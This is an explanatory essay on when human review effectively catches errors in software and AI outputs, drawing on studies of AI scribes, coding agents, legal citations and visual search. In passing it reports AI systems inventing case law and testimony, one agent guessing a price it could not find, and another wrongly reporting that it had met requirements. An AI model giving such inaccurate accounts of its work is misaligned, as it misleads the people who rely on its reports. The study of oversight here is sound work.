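# When human review is an effective control over automated outputs

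## What human review is supposed to do

In human review, a person examines what software has produced and has the power to correct or stop it. Hospitals, benefit offices, factories and courts use it mostly because software is sometimes wrong and a person may catch the mistake before it does harm. According to *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws its lessons from policing, people propose human review more often than any other safeguard for AI in high-stakes work. But the practice is much older than AI, and the same questions arise about a spreadsheet formula or a stock-ordering system.

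A manufacturer may rate an automated function as less risky when a person checks its results. *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software*, guidance the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued in February 2026, explains how medical device manufacturers can establish that the software they use in production is fit for its purpose. In one example, a planning system orders materials and delivers them to the production line. If the system fails, the wrong materials may arrive, but a qualified person checks the materials before anyone uses them and should reject the wrong ones. The manufacturer therefore rates the function as an intermediate process risk, not a high one. In a second example, a similar system also automates the check, and no qualified person looks at the materials first, so the manufacturer rates the function as a high process risk. FDA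 uses that term for software whose failure may cause a quality problem that foreseeably compromises safety.

For a high process risk, FDA recommends testing and other assurance work in proportion to the harm that the device could do to a patient. For anything lower, the work need only match the risk to the production process. The ordering software does the same job in both factories and could cause the same mix-up. The ratings differ only because of one person's check, so the lower rating is correct only if that check works. In its example, FDA assumes that it does. This may well be reasonable when a qualified person checks a delivery of materials, but it would be a poor assumption for many other reviews.

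### Errors, release and controls

An automated output is a draft, score, recommendation, decision or action that software produces, whether the software follows fixed rules or uses AI. A regulated outcome is the result that law or a regulator protects, such as a treatment, a benefit decision, a batch of product or a court filing. When a pharmacy's software prints a dosage label, the label is the output and the patient's treatment is the regulated outcome. An error is a difference between the output and what the facts and applicable rules call for, as when the label reads 50 milligrams but the doctor prescribed 5. Release is the moment the output takes effect on the regulated outcome. In the pharmacy, this happens when the patient leaves with the bottle.

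A prevention control stops an error from arising or taking effect. For example, the pharmacy's software might block the printing of any dose above the maximum for that drug. A detection control finds an error that already exists, as when the pharmacist checks the label against the prescription before handing over the bottle. A recovery control limits or reverses the harm after release. The pharmacy might phone the patient and take the bottle back. Human review before release is therefore a detection control, though a second program could also compare the label with the prescription.

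Other fields divide the work in much the same way. *Medical errors and consequent adverse events in critically ill surgical patients*, a study from a teaching hospital in Delhi, lists three vital parts of a safe system: steps that prevent errors, steps that reveal them and steps that reduce their effects. The US Government Accountability Office, which writes the internal-control standards for federal agencies, emphasized prevention when it revised them as *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025).

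### The chain of conditions

A review stops an error only if the reviewer has access to the evidence of the error, looks at it, recognises that the output is wrong, and acts before release, and if people then use the corrected version. In the pharmacy, the pharmacist needs the prescription as well as the label, has to read both, has to notice that the dose is 50 on one and 5 on the other, and has to hold back the bottle before the patient leaves with it. The new label then has to go on the bottle, and the computer must not print the wrong dose again at the next refill.

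The chance that the whole review succeeds is the product of the chances at each link. The evidence is within reach for some share of the erroneous outputs, reviewers look at it in a share of those cases, they recognise the error in a share of the cases that remain, and so on down to the corrected version. Because no share can exceed the whole, the product can never be larger than its smallest factor. If expert, attentive reviewers with full authority see only a summary, they will catch none of the errors that only the source document reveals. More training would not help them, because they already have the expertise they need.

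Each share has to be calculated from what got through the previous link. Suppose that reviewers open the source file mainly when an output already looks odd to them. They will recognise a high proportion of the errors in the files they open, but that proportion badly overstates the strength of the review because it excludes errors in outputs that looked fine, whose files nobody opened.

Nuclear safety analysts use the same arithmetic for control-room operators. *The NRC's New Human Reliability Analysis Method IDHEAS-ECA* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra) describes how staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission break a human task into detection, understanding, decision-making, execution and coordination between teams. A task may need only some of these, but it fails if any one it needs fails. The analysts therefore multiply the chances of success. They also factor in the chance that the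 action takes longer than the time available. Time pressure can lead people into mistakes even when they have enough time, so the analysts count it among the causes of the other failures. Likewise, a reviewer can run out of time, or have enough and still hurry. Estimating the chance of failure at each step of an actual review requires measurement.

*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* disputes that reviewers can reliably recognise errors in the output of general-purpose AI. It argues that a narrow tool performs one technical task, and the human only has to decide whether the result makes sense in a wider context that the human knows. A general-purpose AI system automates the analysis itself. To find an error in it, the reviewer must already know the correct analysis or derive it independently, so the organisation saves labour only to the extent that it relaxes the review.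 The paper calls it incoherent to expect both the savings and the safety. That does not hold for every output, because checking can take far less work than producing. The person at the production line compares the delivered materials with what the job requires and does not need to redo the ordering. The argument is strong where no such shortcut exists, because a reviewer who has not redone the work is mostly judging whether it looks plausible.

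*The CIEHF White Paper on Human Factors in Barrier Management* (McLeod and Randle, 2017) summarises the position of a British professional body for ergonomics on industrial safety controls. It reserves the word "barrier" for a control that can, on its own, stop a threat from leading to harm in the conditions likely to exist at the time. A control that helps but falls short of this is a "safeguard", and an organisation should not rely on it as a main defence. In the paper's example of a crane overload alarm, the driver should detect and understand the alarm within one second and be able to stop the crane within three. The specification also covers who detects, who decides and who acts, and it leaves the driver no judgement to make about whether to stop. McLeod and Randle complain that safety plans frequently depend on human performance but rarely, if ever, specify the level it must reach.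 "A caseworker reviews the output" has the same fault. FDA's restocking example treats the materials check as a barrier in this sense, since nothing else in the example would keep the wrong materials out of the product.

### Kinds of review

In FDA's restocking example, a person reviews every output before release. This means someone has a chance to catch every error, but it takes a lot of people's time, so organisations look for ways to send them fewer outputs.

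In review of exceptions, a rule or another program selects the outputs that a person should check and lets the rest through. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of hiring software, where a support tool could identify the applicants whose automated evaluation was obviously fair and leave the reviewer considerably fewer cases. The paper also describes conformal prediction, a statistical technique that produces a set of answers containing the right one with at least a chosen probability. If the set has one member, the decision goes through automatically; if it has more, a person chooses among them. Review of exceptions depends on how well the outputs are selected, because an error that the system makes with confidence can be among those that nobody checks.

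Live monitoring means watching a process as it runs and stepping in when something goes wrong. Examples include overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles and standing at a stop button beside a factory robot. Often there is no separate output to approve. The process continues unless the person intervenes, so a lapse of attention has the same effect as an approval.

In sampling after release, reviewers check some of the outputs that have already taken effect. This doesn't help the patients or claimants affected unless it triggers a recovery control. Its main use is to find faults in the system that would otherwise keep producing errors.

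Reconsidering an output after a complaint is a recovery control. It relies on the person affected to detect the error, often with little knowledge of how the output was produced. That person cannot complain about errors they never notice and is unlikely to complain about errors in their favour.

An organisation could truthfully claim "human oversight" of its software under any of these arrangements, but only review before release and live monitoring give a person a chance to stop a particular error in time.

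### What the reviewer needs

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets out a framework for human oversight that covers most of these arrangements. It defines oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. The overseer monitors the system and intervenes when necessary, and oversight is effective when it makes harm less likely and less severe. By that standard, a review that reduces no harm is ineffective, however well the organisation documents it. The framework also distinguishes real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, which can use data from days or weeks of operation to correct the system, and from compliance oversight, which enforces legal and contractual duties.

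Oversight can reduce harm in three ways, which Gaube and colleagues rank from least to most demanding. In handover, the person takes control when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence, and must be aware enough of the situation to do so safely. In error detection, the person identifies inadequate behaviour and decides whether to override it. In synergy, the person intervenes on wrong outputs and leaves right ones alone, so that human and AI together do better than either would separately. A reviewer who rejected everything would miss no errors but would still fail at synergy, because the correct outputs would be rejected too. Most of what organisations call review aims at error detection, but harm from needless corrections counts even when synergy is not the goal.

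In the framework, monitoring succeeds only if the relevant information is available and the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly. Intervention requires that the overseer be capable of acting, which takes authority, skill, willingness and a correct understanding of the situation, and that the intervention be feasible given its effort, cost and urgency. One example in the paper is software that looks for bleeding in CT scans of the head. A radiologist who sees only a probability score lacks information that the scan would supply, while one who spots a false alarm but has no permission to change the report isn't capable of acting on it.

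The conditions for intervention build on Sterz and colleagues, who proposed that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold. Causal power is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. An overseer lacks it if the stop button is broken or the office ignores their objections by default. Epistemic access is knowing enough about the situation, including what to do about it. Self-control is the ability to choose an action and carry it through. A severely sleep-deprived person may lack it, as may anyone whose task is so dull that they cannot keep their attention on it. Fitting intentions means that the overseer wants to reduce the risk. A hiring manager whose job is to invite only the strongest candidates has a reason not to correct an unfair ranking if doing so means inviting people who look weaker on paper.

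Both sets of conditions fit the chain reasonably well, though not one to one:

| Link in the chain | Gaube and colleagues | Sterz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence within reach | Information availability | Epistemic access |
| Reviewer looks | Information detection | Self-control, fitting intentions |
| Reviewer recognises the error | Information interpretation | Epistemic access |
| Reviewer acts before release | Oversight capability, intervention feasibility | Causal power, self-control, fitting intentions |
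| Corrected version is used | Intervention feasibility, coordination between overseers | Causal power |

These frameworks are better for finding a missing condition than for showing that a review works. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave "sufficient" knowledge and power vague because different settings need different amounts, and they do not try to specify how much effectiveness is enough. Gaube and colleagues turned their framework into a template and applied it to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it revealed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. Finding this risk before the software goes live is useful, but it does not show how many errors the overseers would catch.

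### Accountability and discretion

Organisations also want review for reasons other than catching errors, such as accountability, which means that an identifiable person can explain and justify the decision. But a named official may sign and answer for every decision while detecting almost none of the errors, and blaming that official may be unfair. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment involving a drone crash, in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. Moral responsibility typically requires both knowledge and causal influence, so a signature from someone with neither mainly shifts the blame to them. Gaube and colleagues warn that overseers can become scapegoats for failures that designers or organisations caused.

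Another aim of human review is discretion. A benefits officer may depart from a calculation that follows the rules perfectly, because the rules did not foresee the claimant's circumstances. If the organisation judges its reviewers only by how often they correct wrong outputs and leave right ones alone, it will record the officer's decision as a mistake.

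## Which errors a reviewer can see

A pharmacist can find a misprinted dose in seconds by comparing the label with the prescription. But if the doctor prescribed the wrong dose, the two documents agree, and the pharmacist would have to work out the right dose from the patient's age, weight and condition to find the error. Detectability is how easily a person can find an error with the evidence, skill and time available at a given point. It varies so much between kinds of error that a detection rate means little without a description of the errors.

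### Where the evidence lies

A reviewer can see some errors from the output alone, because the output contradicts itself or contains something impossible. In July 2026 the Indiana Court of Appeals complained about a trial transcript that attributed the prosecution's closing argument to the trial court and an objection to the bailiff. A reader who did not attend the trial can see these mistakes, because bailiffs do not make objections. A post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, *Court Notes Apparent AI-Generated Errors in Court Reporter's Transcript* (2026), reproduces the opinion, in which the judges inferred from the types of error that generative AI may have helped prepare the transcript.

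A reviewer can more easily see that an output is wrong than work out what it should say. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a draft note that gave the dose of Keppra, an epilepsy drug, as "one pump" twice a day. The clinician changed this to 500 milligrams. The error was visible in the draft, but the clinician had to get the correct dose from somewhere else.

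A reviewer can see other errors only by comparing the output with a source. Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, found a note in which the software had written "70-year-old" where the doctor had said "17-year-old". Both are plausible ages for a patient, so a reviewer would need the recording or the patient's records to tell which was correct.

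Other errors do not show up when a reviewer compares the output with the file. Suppose tax software applies last year's threshold and produces a letter stating only the taxpayer's income and the tax due. The income matches the records, so an official would have to redo the calculation to find the error.

An omission leaves nothing in the note for a reviewer to question. One doctor in Zhou and colleagues' sample dictated allergies to furosemide, gabapentin, oxcarbazepine and yellow dye, but the software wrote only "yellow dye". A reviewer who checks each statement in the note against the recording will confirm the yellow dye and move on. To find the other three allergies, the reviewer has to check each statement in the recording against the note.

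Bias can be invisible in any single case. *For the record*, a review by O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) of software that writes up medical consultations, reports that speech recognition made more word errors for Black patients than for white patients, and that the gap varied between systems. A doctor correcting one note sees a few wrong words and cannot tell that other patients' notes have fewer. The same goes for drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as the people or the data change. Someone has to compare results across many cases to find either.

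When a reviewer checks a forecast, the evidence that would reveal an error may not exist yet. For example, hospital software may predict that a patient can safely go home, and the doctor may find nothing in the record to contradict it, but the patient returns two days later. A single return is also weak evidence that the forecast was wrong. If the software put the risk of return at 5%, one in twenty such patients should return, so it takes many outcomes to show that the forecasts are wrong. Reviewing outputs one at a time before they are released cannot catch these errors, or errors that appear only across many cases, so an organisation needs other controls for them.

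An error that one reviewer spots easily can be hard for another to see. O'Kane and colleagues describe a dental recording in which the clinician said that a patient should wear an orthodontic facemask for at least 16 hours a day, and the software wrote a minimum of ten minutes. An orthodontist would probably see at once that ten minutes is absurd, but a typist with no dental knowledge would need the recording to catch the error.

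### Why fluent text hides errors

When a tired clerk rushes a letter, a wrong figure often comes with a misspelling or a missing word. These visible slips suggest that the content may be wrong too, so a supervisor can use them to decide which letters to read closely. Speech-recognition software used to leave similar clues, because it often replaced a word with nonsense that sounded like it. In one of the notes Zhou and colleagues studied, a patient who had started lamotrigine, an epilepsy drug, was "initiated on layman will try therapy".

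A language model writes grammatical, well-organised text whether or not the facts are right, so tidy writing is much weaker evidence of accuracy. Guo and colleagues compared AI drafts of 200 clinical notes from 33 specialties with the versions that clinicians finalised. The clinicians mostly changed facts in prose that already read well enough. Of the 713 units of change, which could each involve several kinds of edit, 40% involved orders for tests and procedures, 30% symptoms, 27% medication and only 7% language and style.

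Matsubara, Matsubara and Kotani (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Writing*, show that otherwise sound text can contain a dangerous statement. They gave ChatGPT-5 a set of bullet points about placenta percreta, a severe complication of pregnancy, and asked for a short article. The article was readable and its nine references were all appropriate, but it included the suggestion that well-prepared secondary-level hospitals could now achieve good results with the surgery, which the researchers think should be done only in specialist centres. When they asked ChatGPT to check the article, its response justified the suggestion as consistent with current thinking.

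The researchers had planted the unsafe idea in their own bullet points, and they tried only two medical topics. The experiment therefore shows a model polishing its user's mistake, but doesn't measure how often models introduce their own. Still, Matsubara and colleagues raise a real difficulty. As software makes fewer obvious errors, a larger share of the remaining errors may be silent, meaning that they occur in outputs that look complete and correct. Reviewers could then catch a smaller share of the errors even as the total falls.

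### Checking against a recording

Human review works well for correcting dictated medical notes. O'Kane and colleagues write that it reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. The figures come from a 2018 study by Zhou and colleagues, where they have a more specific meaning.

Zhou and colleagues studied 217 notes that 144 doctors had dictated in 2016 at two American health organisations. Software turned each recording into text, a professional transcriptionist edited the text, and the doctor then reviewed and signed it. The researchers transcribed the audio themselves and compared each version of the note with their transcript. They counted an error as clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone interpreted the note and so affect the patient's future care.

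| Stage | Notes with at least one clinically significant error | Clinically significant errors in all notes |
|---|---|---|
| Software's text | 138 of 217 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 of 217 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the doctor signed | 17 of 217 (7.8%) | 21 |

The percentages are therefore shares of notes with at least one significant error, not shares of errors, so the fall between them is not a detection rate. A transcriptionist and then a doctor reviewed each note, so the percentages also don't show how well a doctor checks a draft alone. The transcriptionists achieved most of the improvement, and doctors roughly halved the number of errors that remained. Zhou and colleagues warn that errors may increase if hospitals leave all the editing to doctors who cannot review their notes adequately.

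Transcriptionists can find these errors because they can check almost any part of the text against the recording. The text should have the same words as the audio, in the same order, so checking takes little judgement about what matters. Nonsense words show where to listen again, and listening also reveals errors that read well, such as "did agree" for "disagreed". The dictations were also short, averaging less than six minutes, and transcriptionists do this work for a living.

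Even so, the review was imperfect. When transcriptionists cannot make out a passage, they leave a blank and question marks for the doctor to fill in. Sixteen signed notes still contained these marks, and in three of them the missing word was clinically significant. Anyone who read the notes could have seen the gaps, so the doctors must have lacked the time or attention to look. The study's error counts are also approximate. When two annotators independently marked a subset of the notes, each missed about a fifth of the errors the other found, though most of the disagreements concerned minor words.

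A reviewer without an independent record is in a much weaker position. In *Arbuckle v. Tanner*, a family case that reached the Nova Scotia Court of Appeal in 2026, the record came from the opposing side. According to a summary by the law firm Gardiner Roberts, *Litigant’s Misuse Of AI Significantly Contributes To Dismissal Of His Unperfected Appeal* (2026), a father appealing a parenting decision had to file a transcript by a certified court reporter. He made one with several AI tools instead and falsely certified that he had ordered a proper one. The mother's lawyer first noticed from the appeal documents themselves that part of the transcript was missing. The father then filed a version that he presented as complete.

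The lawyer had ordered her own transcript from another service and found 39 discrepancies between the two. The father's version misreported some testimony, included some invented testimony, and left out whole exchanges between the judge and the lawyers. His written argument relied on it 24 times. The court dismissed the appeal and found the case "fundamentally tainted by the appellant's conduct", as Mach reported in *Nova Scotia court tosses out self-represented litigant’s appeal after he blames AI* (2026). The case shows why errors in the father's transcript were hard for a reader to see, since invented testimony can look just like real testimony. However, because the certificate was false, it is not an example of an honest review that failed.

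An independent record can be expensive. In a Virginia custody case, a judge reviewed an unchecked machine transcript, found it full of errors and omissions, and refused to release it to an outside writer. The judge warned that such a transcript was especially likely to mislead people who had not taken part in the case. A court reporter who had attended the trial could produce a certified version, but The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Refuses to Release Auto-Generated Transcript in Justin Fairfax Child Custody Trial* (2026) puts the probable price at hundreds of dollars or more.

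### Omissions in AI-drafted notes

Omissions are harder to find even when there is a recording. In Zhou and colleagues' study, one doctor prescribed oxycodone, an opioid, every four hours "as needed" for pain. The software dropped "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the doctor put it back. Across the sample, missing words made up 35% of all errors in the software's text and 41% of those in the signed notes, which suggests that reviewers caught them slightly less often than other errors.

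Omissions are harder to catch in a clinical note written by an AI scribe than in a transcript. The scribe records the conversation between clinician and patient, transcribes it, and uses a language model to write the note. Any word missing from a transcript is an error, but a clinical note should leave out much of the conversation, so the reviewer has to identify everything that is missing and decide which parts mattered.

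In the studies that O'Kane and colleagues reviewed, most of the errors in AI-drafted notes were omissions. The scribes left out relevant content from 3.45% of the sentences in the transcript, while 1.47% of the sentences in the notes contained something that nobody had said. Evaluators judged that 44% of the invented statements could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected, compared with 16.7% of the omissions. But a clinician reading the note can see an invented statement and may remember that the patient never said it.

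The clinician may also have only memory to check the note against, because some products delete the recording and transcript, which protects privacy. A doctor who finishes the day's notes in the evening would then have to remember each conversation well enough to notice what the note left out.

Clinicians do restore some of what is missing. Guo and colleagues counted 1,804 word-level changes, of which 556 were insertions. But a count of edits can't include the omissions that clinicians overlooked.

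In a direct comparison, AI was less likely than clinicians to omit information from notes, but more likely to invent information or include irrelevant detail. A hospital might reasonably prefer the AI's draft and still be wrong to rely on a doctor's review to add what it leaves out.

### Errors that need the right test

Computer code is useful for studying silent errors because researchers can plant a defect and know exactly what would reveal it. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of this kind, run in October 2026 with 36 people who had at least basic Python skills. Each participant asked an AI coding agent to write six short functions, such as one that totals members' charges and refunds. Two of the agent's solutions were correct. Two failed visibly, with the automatic checks rejecting the code and a comment explaining the problem. The other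 two passed the checks but had silent defects. Participants could read the code, run it with their own inputs and question the agent, and the instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functions.

Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). For 34 of the 43 they did not fix, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. The researchers report that participants readily identified the visible failures, but there is no comparable rate for these because participants could not submit a task until its checks passed.

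In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than the compulsory checks, but often what they did was too general to help, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own work. In 35 cases a participant ran a test or asked a question that produced evidence of the defect, and in 30 of those the participant recognised it. In four of those 30 cases the participant still failed to fix the defect, and in two other cases a participant fixed it without any targeted test. So people were fairly good at recognising a defect once they had evidence of it, but in about half the cases they never produced any.

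Some defects were much easier to expose than others. The code for charges and refunds ignored refunds, and nine of the 12 participants fixed it. A charge followed by an equal refund should leave a balance of zero, so one simple test exposes the defect. Another function was supposed to merge overlapping classes in a room's timetable, but it also merged classes that ran back to back. Only one of the 12 participants fixed that. To expose it, participants had to think of testing a class that starts exactly when another ends. Participants' average confidence was above 4 out of 5 on both tasks.

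Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Participants also improved from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. They checked about as often as before, but more of their checks addressed the task's requirements.

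The 39% depends heavily on which six defects the researchers chose, and at least one participant made less effort because the tasks seemed unimportant, so it is not a general detection rate for silent errors. Checking and feeling confident are both poor signs that someone has looked in the right place, and this finding is more likely to carry over to other work.

### The cost of checking

Participants in that experiment spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed a silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends partly on how long the work would take without the software.

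Using software and reviewing its output saves labour when C + pR is less than P, where C is the time it takes to check an output, p is the share of outputs the reviewer corrects, R is the time it takes to correct one, and P is the time it takes to produce one from scratch. Suppose an official can write a letter in 10 minutes or check a draft in 3, and has to rewrite one draft in ten from scratch. The average time per letter is 4 minutes, a saving of 6. If a proper check means working through the claimant's file again, C might rise to 9 minutes. The average would then be 10 minutes, the same as without the software.

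Real figures for C are scarce. In simulations that O'Kane and colleagues cite, clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each AI-drafted note. At that rate, editing saves time for a doctor who would have needed ten minutes to write the note but adds time for one who would have needed four.

Review takes more effort when the reviewer does not know the work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who use coding agents, 12 of them at one technology company. Developers found the agents' code slower to review than their own, and one spent a long time trying to understand the code just to change something as small as a font size. Because an agent that fixes one problem may alter other parts of the code, developers felt they had to review all of it again after each fix.

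Many of the developers saved time by checking something easier. They read the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it, relied on passing tests, or skimmed a summary of the changes. One developer reviewed every line of a feature written in Go, a language they had not known a month earlier, thought the lines "looked legit", and shipped it. Reading every line takes a lot of time, and a reviewer who cannot tell good code from bad will find few errors that way.

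If a full check takes as much effort as the work itself, the organisation may as well have a person do the work, unless an error would be so harmful that the work is worth doing twice. For example, a pharmacist might independently calculate the dose of a dangerous drug and compare the result with the computer's, because two results that agree are better evidence than one result that a person has approved.

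A check can also take more time than it saves. Suppose one letter in 200 is wrong, the reviewer catches half of the wrong ones, and each catch saves the office an hour of later work. The check then saves one hour for every 400 letters, or nine seconds per letter. A check that takes longer than that loses the office time, but a much longer one may be justified if the errors also harm the people who receive the letters and the check can reveal those errors.

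### Sources and explanations as aids to checking

Designers have tried to make checking easier by having software show its sources or explain its answers. In many early experiments, people made no better decisions with an explanation than without one. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued in 2023 that an explanation helps only if it lets the person verify the answer, which most explanations do not. The same year, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues published experiments in which people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Explanations made people less likely to accept wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer much easier to check.

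Later tests with AI agents have had mixed results. An agent may take dozens of steps to answer a question, and it typically shows its user a record of them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of such records, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The agent, Magentic-UI, uses a web browser to carry out its user's requests.

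In the first study, participants used the existing display, which lists the agent's plan and actions alongside screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. The agent's most common error, made six times, was to estimate the youth price after failing to find it. Three participants noticed this, but none of them arrived at the right answer. Participants complained that the record was long and repetitive.

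For the second study, the researchers designed three shorter summaries and asked participants to judge answers that the agent had already produced. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a short text linked its statements to screenshots, and a "specification" listed what the answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed. Participants correctly judged 39% of the faulty answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. Judging an answer took almost nine minutes with the specification and six and a half with each of the others. Each summary came with different questions, so the comparison is only rough.

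Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. But an agent can follow a sensible plan and still copy the wrong price from a web page, and a flowchart of the plan will look the same whether the price is right or wrong.

The third study tested a new interface that combined the specification with links into the full record. Each participant judged four answers with it and four with a version of the old display, and half of the answers in each set were wrong. Participants were right 77% of the time with the new interface and 73% with the old one. When they correctly rejected a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the old one. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the old one.

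The published averages imply that participants rejected 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, and that accuracy was slightly higher with the new one only because nobody rejected a correct answer with it, whereas two people did with the old one. A study of 12 participants is too small to rule out a useful improvement in accuracy, and the gain in speed is also uncertain. Participants could use the web, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the interfaces.

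The rise in misplaced confidence may have come partly from the green check marks beside the requirements. The researchers prepared these by hand from the agent's own account, so the interface showed a check mark even when the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement. A link to the original web page is more useful because it lets the reviewer verify the agent's account, and highlighting the relevant line saves searching for it. One participant said they might have missed the information without the highlighting.

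Links to sources don't show what the agent never looked at. One participant could check particular facts but had to trust that the search was complete. Another preferred the specification because it showed what the agent could not find, while the other two summaries suggested unwarranted confidence in the result.

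## Attention, workload and rare errors

In the coding experiment, participants usually recognised a defect once a test exposed it, but about half the time they never ran such a test. Reviewers at work also miss errors because they do not check for them, even when checking would take a minute.

### Fabricated citations

An AI model that drafts a legal argument may cite a court case that does not exist. Lawyers and litigants still file these invented cases, although anyone can discover the error by looking the case up and free tools can help. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes tools from the Free Law Project, a US non-profit, that compare citations with court records.

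The researcher Damien Charlotin maintains a database of court decisions about such filings. It held about 712 decisions at the end of 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). The quarterly figures fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376. Charlotin had logged 117 for the fourth quarter when Robert's article appeared, less than two months into that quarter. He mostly credits better AI models for the decline, but recent cases may reach the database late.

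The database can't show how often people fail to check, because it includes only the errors that a court noticed and leaves out the filings that someone checked properly. All things considered, Charlotin does not think there are many cases. Most involve people representing themselves, who may not know that AI makes up case law.

Lawyers know that they have to check, but some file without doing so. In the trademark case *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, 14 of the 60 cases cited in one brief did not exist. According to Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026), the lawyer had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never personally checked the citations. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists a Utah petition whose false citations came from a law clerk's ChatGPT query. Neither of the lawyers responsible reviewed it before filing.

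Courts have also failed to catch errors in AI output. The judge in a Mississippi case issued an order that cited a nonexistent decision and attributed statements to fictitious people, and in October 2026 a US appeals court took the case away from him or her. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) explains that a law clerk had used generative AI, and that the judge's court conceded the draft should never have gone on the record.

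Scientific publishing has the problem on a larger scale. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 contained 146,932 references to works that do not exist. Preprint moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them. The papers averaged about 44 references, and nearly all references are genuine, so an editor who looked up every one would usually spend a long time and find no fake ones.

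### Long watches and rare targets

People find it hard to keep watching for something that seldom happens. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move around a dial in small steps for two hours and report the occasional double step. They missed more double steps after the first half-hour. Psychologists call this kind of sustained attention "vigilance". Its decline is particularly dangerous in live monitoring, where someone can miss a signal during a lapse of a few seconds.

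A person reviewing a document has an advantage over Mackworth's participants. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in vigilance experiments typically disappear quickly, whereas an X-ray stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. A draft letter also stays on the screen, so the reviewer can look for as long as necessary, but may stop too early.

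People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is known as the prevalence effect. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), participants searched cluttered images for a tool. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Someone who has seen dozens of images without a tool learns that a quick "no" is nearly always right, so they give up sooner and demand stronger evidence before saying "yes".

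Later experiments have confirmed the effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets when at most 10% of images contain one. Training doesn't remove the problem, since *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites evidence that radiologists and airport security officers are susceptible too.

A reviewer may also be good at finding common errors and poor at finding rare ones. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players' detection rate was 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% for items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A pharmacist who often corrects misprinted doses might likewise overlook a label with another patient's name.

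Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. Some misses in laboratories are slips, in which a participant who has pressed "no" hundreds of times presses it again before noticing the target. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people and attributed their misses mainly to drifting attention. But *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* found that people missed more of whichever target was rarer even when the total number of targets stayed the same, which a general loss of vigilance would not explain. The right remedy depends on the cause. An "undo" button helps with slips and a break may help with a wandering mind, but neither gives a reviewer a reason to look for an error they have almost never seen.

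These experiments used pictures, so the miss rates may not apply to reviews of letters, claims or computer code. The effect should be weaker where the reviewer follows a fixed procedure. For example, a pharmacist who always compares the name, drug and dose on the label with the prescription does not have to decide when to stop searching.

### When better software makes reviewers miss more

When errors become rarer, reviewers may catch a smaller share of them. Buying more accurate software can therefore lower the detection rate of the same reviewers.

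Reviewers may miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, yet let fewer through overall. Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong and *m* the share of those errors that the reviewer misses. Ignoring any errors the reviewer introduces, the share still wrong at release is *e* × *m*. With Wolfe and colleagues' figures, this falls from 3.5% (50% × 7%) to 0.3% (1% × 30%) as errors become rarer.

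In the invented examples below, an office replaces its old software.

| Software | Outputs that are wrong | Errors the reviewer misses | Outputs still wrong at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 10% | 20% | 2.0% |
| New, reviewer slightly less alert | 4% | 40% | 1.6% |
| New, reviewer much less alert | 4% | 60% | 2.4% |
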